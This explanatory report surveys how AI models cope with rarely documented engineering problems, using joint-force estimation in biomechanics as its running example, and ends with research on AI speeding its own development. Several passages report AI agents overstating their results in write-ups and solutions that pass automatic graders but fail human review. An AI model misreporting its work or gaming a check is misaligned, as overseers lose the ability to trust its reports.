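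Fine-tuning on specialist data can also damage other abilities. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 7.7% to 14.8%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. When they fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 conversations, its score on a standard mathematics test fell from 71.6% to 46.2%.

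The drop in the science score overstates how much the model forgot. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 10.1% suggests that many answers were unfinished or in a form the grader couldn't read. An engineer would still need a second model for other questions if the one fine-tuned on wrist surgery no longer answered them properly.

More data from the field mainly addresses thin documentation. It addresses thin measurement only if the new data are measurements.

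### Simulated data and the gap to reality

A simulator can turn a few known rules into millions of examples with exact answers, but every example contains the simulator's assumptions. Suppose a simulator generates a million elbow problems in which the biceps works alone with a moment arm of 0.04 m. A network trained on them would give 484 N for the load in the earlier example. The right answer for a person with a moment arm of 0.03 m is 646 N, and training on another million examples from the same simulator would not reduce the error.

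Developers often vary the uncertain values in the simulator, a technique known as domain randomisation. Let the moment arm vary evenly between 0.03 m and 0.05 m, but leave it out of the network's inputs. The network then can't tell one person from another, and the answer with the lowest average squared error is the mean force:

19.37 × (average of 1/r) ≈ 19.37 × 25.5 ≈ 495 N

The correct answers range from 387 N to 646 N. Varying the moment arm helps only if the inputs include it or something that reveals it, such as a scan.

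According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), controllers for legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Their developers vary the physics in the simulator and add learned models of how the motors respond. A robot also senses its own motion and can correct its balance at every step. This feedback probably makes it tolerant of small errors in the simulator, but a single estimate of the force in a knee has no such feedback to correct it.

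Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, directly measured how much accuracy is lost between simulation and reality. They filmed tiny glass beads in a water tunnel to track how water flows around cylinders and foils, and recorded the light from a burner. They also simulated every experiment with the same settings. They trained networks to predict how the flow develops and tested all of them on real measurements. The table gives the relative error (the size of the error as a fraction of the size of the true values), averaged over ten networks.

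| Experiment | Trained on simulations | Trained on measurements | Simulations first, then measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 0.236 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Cylinder with controlled motion | 0.195 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| Cylinder that vibrates in the flow | 0.243 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Foil | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

Measurements roughly halved the error in these four experiments. Across all the networks and experiments, including the burner, the reduction ranged from 9% to 79%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to simplified physics and numerical errors in the simulations, and to noise in the measurements. A lack of coverage can't explain it, since the simulations covered the same settings as the experiments.

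Simulations were still useful as a first stage of training. They lowered the average error by 4% to 18% compared with training on measurements alone, and most networks needed fewer training steps on the measurements. But all the tests used the same equipment as the training measurements, so some of the benefit of real data may come from learning the quirks of one tunnel and its cameras. That benefit would not carry over to another laboratory.

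Fine-tuning on measurements can overwrite correct physics that a network learned from simulations. *PhysGuard* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in one network that predicts the flow behind a cylinder. Fine-tuning raised the network's R² from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved its predictions of fine detail, but its error on the large swirls behind the cylinder grew by 15%.

PhysGuard reduces this problem in two steps. It first uses simulated examples to find the directions in which a small change to the parameters alters the predictions most. During fine-tuning, it then removes the part of each update that lies along those directions:

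g′ = g − U Uᵀ g

Here g is the update computed from the measurements, and the columns of U are the protected directions. With this restriction, the same network reached an R² of 0.89, and its large-scale error fell to 17% below the starting value. The benefit was small in experiments where ordinary fine-tuning already worked well.

PhysGuard protects whatever matters most in the simulated data from correction, even if it is wrong. The simulator's large-scale flow was mostly right for the water tunnel. But a wrong moment arm in an elbow simulator would affect every predicted force, so PhysGuard could well preserve the error.

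Simulated data work best for new combinations whose rules are known. The previous section's simulated bodies with one short leg are an example, since the same laws of motion apply to an uneven body. Simulated data can't make up for sparse measurements, because the simulator has to use a guess for each missing value.

### Physical laws built into the network

Developers can also train a network to obey a physical law directly. In a physics-informed neural network, the loss has an extra term that grows when the output violates a known equation:

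loss = error on the examples + λ · (violation of the equation)²

The weight λ sets how much the law counts. The second term can be computed without correct answers, so the developer can apply it to situations that have no data. The network then has to learn less from examples.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026) compared a physics-guided network with an ordinary one on flow through channels with one to three inlets. On new channels of this kind, the physics-guided network's error was about a tenth of the ordinary network's.

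A stricter approach keeps part of the conventional solver. *A Hybrid GNN-FEM Framework for Phase-Field Fracture Simulation* (2026) combines a neural network with the finite element method to predict how a crack grows. When the researchers added a circular hole to the cracked part, a shape absent from the training data, the hybrid closely matched a full simulation, including the part's peak load and its weakening afterwards. A purely data-driven network gave physically inconsistent predictions for the new shape. The researchers compared the hybrid with another simulation rather than a broken specimen, so the test shows that it reproduces the solver, including any mistakes in it.

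The elbow with two muscles shows what a physical law leaves open. The extra term in the loss would be

(0.04 F₁ + 0.02 F₂ − 19.37)²

A loss term that penalizes violations of Newton's laws is zero for every pair of muscle forces that balances the load, so it doesn't favor any of them. A developer could add the rule of least squared stress to the loss, but training would then enforce that assumption as firmly as it enforces Newton's laws.

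A wrong constant has the same effect. If the 0.04 in the equation describes another person's arm, the network learns to satisfy the wrong equation exactly. Built-in laws therefore help when the parts are known and only their arrangement is new. For a rare patient, they rule out impossible answers but don't identify the right one.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, not worked solutions. The score can come from a verifier, which is any way to check an answer, such as a test suite or a simulator. For requests with no single right answer, developers instead use a reward model, a separate network that has learned which responses people prefer.

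Yin and colleagues studied whether gains from one kind of training carry over to the other. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the training problems and the source of the reward, so nobody could tell which mattered. In their main experiments, they trained copies of one model with the same method on 5,000 prompts each, and changed only the type of prompt and the type of reward. The table shows four of the results as percentages.

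| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, although the model never saw a correct answer. But training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on conversation did. Changing the reward for the mathematics problems made little difference, so good conversation required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

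The results can be explained by reinforcement learning making the model better at using abilities it already had, so they don't show that training on almost anything will improve rare engineering skills too. A thousand conversation prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics, though they probably taught the model little mathematics. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Scores on the science questions, which depend more on specific knowledge, improved less and not in every version.

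If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning could help with rare facts that a model has stored but seldom recalls. It would not add a moment arm that was missing from the training data.

The study was also limited to small models that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, and it didn't test long tasks with tools or any engineering problems. Another language model judged the conversations. A second judge gave much lower scores (21.9% instead of 61.2% for the best version) but ranked the versions it checked in the same order.

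Programs can verify only part of the work in biomechanics. A program can check whether the muscle forces a model predicts balance the moment at the elbow, but it would give the same top score to every pair of forces that does. A reward model would probably favour forces similar to published ones, which would not help with an unusual patient. The method therefore suits rarely documented procedures whose answers a computer can calculate, and new combinations of those procedures.

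### Documents and solvers at the time of use

A model can also look up what it lacks while it works. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that this lets agents handle cases that no training set covers. In their view, no practical adjustment of a model's parameters would let it solve two kinds of problem to within a chosen error. Some need information that is neither in the model nor in the data available for adjusting it, such as a private document. Others need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. An agent can open the document or run a calculator, so it can solve more problems than the model alone.

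Wang and colleagues show formally that outside resources extend what a model can do whenever they supply something its parameters lack. They call this result "tautological by design", and in practice the benefit depends on whether a suitable resource exists. Retrieval greatly improved answers about rare facts in the earlier study of trivia questions. A search tool can likewise find a moment arm printed in the appendix of a surgical paper, but not one that nobody has measured.

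The comparison also gives the agent a document that the model never had. A developer who had the document in time could train the model on it, though a model can easily miss a rare fact that its training data mentions only once. Wang and colleagues accept that agents can fail in new ways, such as by using the wrong documents or accumulating errors over many steps. They also withdraw an earlier claim that agents can do everything that changing the model can do.

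Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, tested an agent with a solver. MarkovSim is a harness that lets a language model operate Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. It divides the work into three phases:

1. The agent asks the engineer for any missing information and writes a specification.
2. It drafts a plan made up of small steps, which the engineer approves.
3. It builds the model one step at a time. After each step it checks that the software ran without errors and that the result matches the intended physics, partly by looking at pictures of the model.

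Each run took more than 500 calls to the language model. To keep the conversation from growing too long for the language model to handle, the harness regularly clears it and starts again from a short description of the current step and the model built so far. The full record stays on disk, where the agent can consult it.

Lei and colleagues ran six standard problems three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value. One failed run ended without a result after a mix-up of units between steps. The other gave a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, which swaps tension and compression. Both layers of checks and the reviewer missed this error.

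A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer and reviewed the work at 134 points. It asked for 27 corrections. All of them concerned the engineering problem, such as the direction of a load or the shape shown in a drawing, and none concerned the operation of the software. The 16 successes therefore don't show what Sonnet 4.5 could do without supervision.

The six problems are also a weak test of whether the model can solve rarely documented problems, because they come from published test collections, one of them from 1986, and the model may have seen them in training. Lei and colleagues did not run the same model without their harness, so it is unknown how much the harness contributed to the success. The results are better evidence that tools and frequent checks can keep a long task on track.

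The 27 corrections support a common objection to relying on tools, which is that a solver helps only if the model gives it the right problem. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a request to model a cube under compression that gives no size, material or load. Without the first phase, the language model wrote a complete program for a 10 mm steel cube and squeezed it by 0.5 mm. For the purely elastic steel in that program, this means a stress of roughly

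200,000 MPa × 0.5/10 = 10,000 MPa

which is many times what ordinary steel can bear. Abaqus would solve the equations correctly all the same.

A simulator would also run without errors if an agent gave it a healthy person's moment arms for a reconstructed wrist, or left out a tense patient's triceps, and checks on the equations would not reveal the mistake. The agent has to know that the surgery changes the moment arms, or at least know to ask. The agent in the previous section that looked for a file labelled "hurdle" likewise had the tools it needed but chose the wrong approach.

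Access to documents and solvers is probably the best remedy when a problem is rarely documented, provided that something relevant has been published. These tools also help with new combinations of parts, because a solver applies the same equations to any arrangement. When few measurements exist, they mainly help an agent identify which value is missing and ask for it.

### What the added cases have to cover

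In *ChannelFlow-Tools* (2025), networks were trained on fluid flow past obstacles from five families of shapes, then tested on a sixth. Every network made larger errors on the new family than on the familiar ones, whichever family was left out of training. Five families were evidently not enough for the networks to learn a general rule for flow past obstacles.

*HyperShape* (2026) varied the training shapes for networks that predict how soft material deforms. In two dimensions, networks trained on more diverse shapes did better on unfamiliar ones. In three dimensions, networks trained on random shapes did not make meaningful predictions for real human livers. The random shapes were varied, but too few resembled a liver. Networks trained on altered versions of one real liver did much better on other people's livers, but were less accurate the more those livers differed from the original. Artificial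 anatomy can also fail to represent real patients. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (2026), real patients' aortas lay outside the distribution of the artificial aortas used for training.

Adding the wrong kind of variety to training data may even make a network's predictions worse. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a network that replaces part of a simulation of matter and radiation. It predicted energy changes poorly on a run it had not trained on. The researchers suspected that the data were too uniform, so they trained it on simulations at two resolutions instead of one. This added variety in resolution, but the test used denser matter than the training simulations, and R² for the energy changes fell from −0.08 to −0.92.

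These results agree with the sphere experiment and show more specifically what a network would need for the reconstructed wrist. Simulations of thousands of healthy wrists would add little. Simulations of wrists with the same bones removed would be much closer to the problem, but their moment arms would have to come from measurements, such as those on the eight cadaver arms. The network would also need an input that distinguishes one patient from another, or it would predict something like the average for all of them. With all of this, it might reproduce the simulator accurately for a new patient, but the simulator would still have to assume how the muscles share the load.

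## What self-improving AI has shown, and what it would have to achieve here

The remedies so far all rely on people to choose the data, build the simulator or find the documents. An AI system that improved itself could take over some of that work. How much this would help with a reconstructed wrist depends on what the system improves and how it checks whether a change worked.

### Answers, training and the improver

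Suppose an AI system writes a program to calculate the force in a knee. It might test the program and correct a mistake in the units, which would improve the program but leave the system unchanged. It might also collect a thousand programs that passed their tests and train on them. Its later programs would be better, but the training procedure would still be the one its developers wrote. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to get better at improving itself, so that each round helps the next. For example, the first round of training might teach it which failed programs are worth studying, making the second round more productive.

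*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines recursion by two links. First, what a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the improver, the part that revises the learning procedure, must use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. A fixed procedure can keep producing better models without either link.

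Most research on self-improvement is not recursive in this sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, about three-quarters of them from 2026. Nearly all describe bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, outside measure of quality. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the measure. The largest category, 393 papers, covers systems that improve while in use, and another 340 cover systems that train on data or rewards they generate themselves. Only 139 are about automating AI research. The survey can't cover companies' unpublished research, which may include the most advanced work.

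### Faster AI research

The best evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

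The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

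METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. If the causes simply add up, a doubled pace would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier one without AI. Outsiders can't check this share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People also remain essential. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

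The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from such training a year later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

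A one-time gain from reasoning should leave progress faster but steady, whereas AI that contributes more and more to its own development should make progress speed up again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

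Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in nats, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token now rises by about 17% a year, up from about 2%.

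OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a model could improve a lot by this measure without learning anything about wrists. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out what models learn in that later stage.

The faster fall in loss may not come from AI research assistants either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human research, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, within a few months. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is true, but prefers it until someone offers a better one.

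### Inventing a method and proving a theorem

Inventing a better way to train models is closer to recursive self-improvement than writing code faster is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

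Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, and other inventions may be easier. But the agents could measure the result of every experiment, so they didn't fail for lack of a verifier. They had to come up with an idea worth testing, and each test was slow and expensive.

AI did much better in mathematics in 2026. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Nobody had documented these answers, so the model could not have recalled them from its training data.

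A missing answer therefore doesn't by itself stop a system that knows the rules and can check each attempt. Much of theoretical mechanics meets both conditions. A system could derive the equations for an unusual linkage and have a proof checker confirm every step. But the moment arms would be assumptions in the proof, and a proof checker can't verify that they are right for a particular patient.

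### Why the verifier matters

Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where the checks on a model's work are strongest. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and works less well in fields where no program can. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

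In one study in the survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions improved style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. A model that revised its own report on a patient's knee might likewise explain a wrong force more clearly without correcting it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and sorted them by how each field checks its practical work. Their scale has five levels, which would look something like this in biomechanics:

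| Level | Type of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program or an exact answer | Do the muscle forces balance the load? |
| 2 | Simulation | Does the simulated body climb the stairs? |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Does the program reproduce published knee forces? |
| 4 | An experiment with an instrument | Does the prediction match a new patient's implant? |
| 5 | Expert judgement | Does a surgeon find the plan sensible? |

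Of the 55 loops, 53 were at levels 1 to 3. The other two were a robotic manipulation loop at level 4 and a law loop at level 5. The 33 loops that the researchers added in August 2026 were all at level 1 or 2.

Fields where results are easy to check might have more loops because models are already better at those fields. Tan and colleagues tested this in the 17 fields for which they had a measure of models' knowledge. The type of check still predicted the number of loops after they accounted for knowledge (a partial correlation of −0.67). When they accounted for the type of check instead, the link between knowledge and the number of loops weakened (0.45) and was no longer statistically significant. With only 17 fields, this doesn't rule out an effect of knowledge. The researchers also assigned the levels themselves, and they counted loops without measuring how much each one achieved.

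A self-improving system could therefore start on the parts of biomechanics where answers are easy to check. A force plate records when each foot touches the ground, so a system could practise detecting footfalls from video and score itself against that record. Dividing a joint moment among muscles is harder to practise because too many different answers pass the easy checks.

### Scores that rise while the answers get worse

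An imperfect check can mislead a system that relies on it for many rounds. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, if the candidates can be any programs and the check must always reach a decision.

Suppose that such a check exists, and that the current program outputs 0 when the right output is 1. Someone can then write a new program that runs the check on itself, outputs 0 if the check accepts it, and outputs 1 if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way, because it accepts a program no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement. Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness to the check doesn't help, even if the check is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

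This proof assumes that some candidate can exploit the check, and it places no limit on how long programs run. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a system can find every candidate that raises a particular test score. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

The earlier elbow simulator shows how this could happen without any trick. Its biceps moment arm is wrong for the patient, so it gives a muscle force of 484 N when the true force is 646 N. If a system starts by predicting 600 N and accepts any update that brings its prediction closer to the simulator's value, those updates will leave the prediction further from the true force than it was at the start.

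| Version | Prediction (N) | Error against the simulator (N) | Error in the patient (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 116 | 46 |
| 2 | 560 | 76 | 86 |
| 3 | 520 | 36 | 126 |
| 4 | 484 | 0 | 162 |

Every update passes the check but makes the prediction worse for the patient. More rounds wouldn't help, because the system reaches a perfect score at version 4.

A system that trains on its own output also risks model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose that one in 1,000 recordings shows a certain reconstructed wrist, and that each generation of the model trains on 1,000 recordings generated by the last one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the chance that the first new training set contains no such wrist is

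0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model trained without examples of this wrist won't generate any for later models, so the losses accumulate. After five generations, the chance that the wrist has disappeared from the training data is about 73%.

Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original recordings in every training set. A verifier that only removes wrong examples would not prevent it, because it can't restore missing cases. Model collapse is therefore a particular danger for rarely documented subjects, and average performance might hardly change as they disappear.

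### Practice in the physical world

Physical practice is much harder to automate than programming. Luo and colleagues point out that a software agent can usually restore an earlier version after a failed change, but a robot can't undo damage to an object or wear on its gripper. Each trial also takes time on the robot, a person or machine has to reset the scene, and the sensors may register the wrong outcome. If a robot records a failed grasp as a success, it may learn to repeat the failure.

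Luo and colleagues identify four conditions that determine whether a gain from one round carries forward to the next. Their running example is a robot that keeps missing the same grasp. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to a model of joint forces.

| Condition | How the robot could fail | How a joint-force model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback covers what the system still lacks | It practises grasps it already does well | It trains on more healthy walkers |
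| The system can use what it learns | It improves a model of contact that its controller can't use | It gets scans but has no input for moment arms |
| The gain survives changes | Its fix stops working with a new gripper | Its correction fits one laboratory's markers |
| Practice stays safe and affordable | It practises until the gripper wears out | It needs more trials than a patient can manage |

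Most of the reviewed studies are about robots that handle objects. Some of these robots got better at a task, some learned later tasks more easily, and some systems improved the learning procedure itself. None of the physical studies isolated a gain from recursion.

NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* (2026) shows how much of the practice can already run without people. It is a harness that lets coding agents, such as Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, improve the programs that control real robots. The robots' tasks include inserting pins and threading and cutting zip ties. A typical round has four steps:

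1. The system returns the objects to a random starting position.
2. The robot attempts the task.
3. The system scores the result. For a zip tie, it finds the head and the strap in two camera views, judges from each view whether the strap has gone through, and combines the two judgements.
4. The agents study the records and the research literature, then change the control program or the way it learns.

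The trained policies reached a 99% success rate, but by a measure called pass@8. This normally counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% on this measure:

1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99

In one search, the agents tried more than 80 ideas within a few hours. The best one shown raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. A timeline of the work also lists a 12.5-point gain from a step labelled "Re-evaluate". If the agents just tested the same program again in that step, the noise in the scores was larger than the effect of their best idea.

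Larger teams of agents succeeded sooner but used more computing in total, and each robot spent more time idle while the agents read one another's results. ENPIRE improves a robot's learning procedure, which is where Luo and colleagues think physical recursive self-improvement would begin. It doesn't show that the agents became better at finding improvements.

Luo and colleagues propose a two-round test to establish that. It would mainly check whether knowing why earlier repairs worked makes the next revision better. For knee forces, the test could start with two copies of a system that has already completed one round of improvement. One copy would keep its notes on which changes worked and why, while the other would lose them. Both would then get the same new recordings and computing time. If the copy with the notes improved more, the notes must have helped. A further round could test whether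 an improver that has itself been improved also helps produce its own next improvement.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is some evidence that ability can transfer from language to another modality. But OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the model may have been trained on a lot of robot control data.

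Controlling a humanoid robot also avoids muscle redundancy, because most robot joints have one motor each. In the earlier experiment with a muscle-driven body, the related model GPT-6 Astra couldn't keep the body up for much more than two seconds, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

### What a system would need for joint forces

A self-improving system first has to detect that a problem is unfamiliar. A reconstructed wrist can look normal on video, and a program that uses ordinary moment arms will still produce muscle forces that balance the load. Comparing the recording with the training data could reveal an unusual movement, but not an unusual tendon position that neither contains. The system would have to find the operation in the patient's notes or request that information. Researchers could test this detection on a mix of healthy and operated wrists by checking whether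 the system reports more uncertainty when its errors are larger.

It then has to choose measurements that would reduce its uncertainty. For the two-muscle elbow, the balance of moments gives F₂ ≈ 969 − 2F₁, where F₁ is the force in the biceps and F₂ the force in the brachialis. The joint force is therefore

F₁ + F₂ − 64 ≈ 905 − F₁

With no other information, it could be anywhere from 420 to 905 N. Weighing the load more accurately or adding another hundred videos of the same arm would hardly narrow this range. Estimating the biceps force to within 50 N would narrow the range to 100 N. Such an estimate is hard to get from a living person, so the system also has to weigh what it would learn against the cost and discomfort.

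The AI has to combine different kinds of data in one physical model. Video provides the joint angles, force plates measure the push of the ground, scans show moment arms and muscle sizes, and the surgeon's notes list missing bones. An AI model might interpret each of these well and still fail to combine them. A simple test is to change one value and check whether the AI updates the rest of the calculation correctly. If a scan report gives the biceps moment arm as 3 cm instead of 4 cm, the calculated force should rise by a third when the biceps works alone, even though the video is the same.

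Predictions also have to match real measurements, since a simulator can contain the same errors as the system. For joint contact forces, those measurements have to come from implants like those described earlier. Finally, the improvement has to carry over to other people and activities. Better predictions for older patients walking on level ground may not mean better predictions for a sprinter.

### Thirty-two people

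A sample-size calculation shows how expensive it would be to check a single improvement. Suppose a developer has two versions of a program that predicts knee forces, and the new version lowers the average error by 0.1 body weights. Both versions make predictions for the same people, so the developer can compare their errors person by person. Assume that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 body weights. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is

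n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 31.4

or 32 people. A more exact calculation for small samples gives 34. With only the six patients in the CAMS-Knee dataset, the same formula gives 0.23 body weights as the smallest improvement that the developer could reliably detect.

If a software test takes ten seconds, 32 tests take less than six minutes, and a computer can run many of them at once. Measuring 32 people for half a day each takes 16 days in the laboratory, and all of them would need instrumented implants.

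Once the recordings exist, the system can test new versions on them almost as easily as it tests software. But it would soon start selecting changes that happen to suit those 32 people. If it tried 100 changes that made no real difference, two or three would probably look like significant improvements by chance. The final version would need a test on new people.

Showing recursion, where the improver itself gets better, could take far more people. Suppose the error starts at 0.5 body weights and a fixed procedure cuts it by 10% in each round, leaving 0.405 after two rounds. If a better improver cuts it by 15% in the second round, the error is 0.3825, a difference of 0.0225. Detecting that difference would take about 620 people with the same standard deviation. Two closely related versions would probably make similar errors, which would lower the standard deviation of the difference between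 them. If it were 0.05, the test would need 39 people.

### Less data or more practice

Faster AI research might still produce systems that need much less data. A person who understands levers can learn about a new operation from one short description, and a better learning method might let a model do the same. The measurements from eight cadaver arms might then be enough for the model to learn how the operation changes the moment arms.

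A system could also create some of its own practice problems. It may be able to pose a mechanics problem and check the answer before it can reliably solve the problem. Training on such problems would let it pose harder ones, and a solver could check the answers. This could work well for thinly documented methods and new combinations, where the rules are known.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research won't quickly lead to broad ability, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most tasks, the training data contain descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the task. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Simulated practice doesn't help either, because a system that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether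 its simulation is any good. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic graders of one well-known test.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to biomechanics. Reed thinks some data can come only from markets, where people reveal preferences that nobody could know in advance. Muscle forces don't depend on anyone's preferences, and a laboratory can study them without selling a product to millions of people. Reed also makes an exception for programming, because the text a programmer writes is the task itself. The same is true of deriving equations and writing simulation code, which make up much of the work in biomechanics.

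But the argument about missing data is convincing for a moment arm that nobody has measured. A better learner might estimate it well from similar patients, but someone would still have to measure new patients to find out. The number of new patients needed depends on how much the errors vary between people and on the smallest improvement that matters, so a faster learner doesn't automatically reduce it. Better research could reduce it, for example through more precise measurements. If these halved the standard deviation in the knee example to 0.1 body weights, the same formula would give 8 people instead of 32.
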